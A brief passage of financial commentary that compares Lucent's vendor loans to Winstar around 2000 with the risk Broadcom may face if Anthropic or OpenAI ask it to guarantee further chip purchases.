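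The case against the analogy is stronger for the next year or two, but the case for it gets stronger towards 2030. Lucent's loans also looked safest in May 2000, when Winstar had just repaid everything it owed. Lucent got hurt because it then lent again, on weaker security, to keep the orders coming. Broadcom will face a similar decision if Anthropic or OpenAI asks it to guarantee another round of chips.
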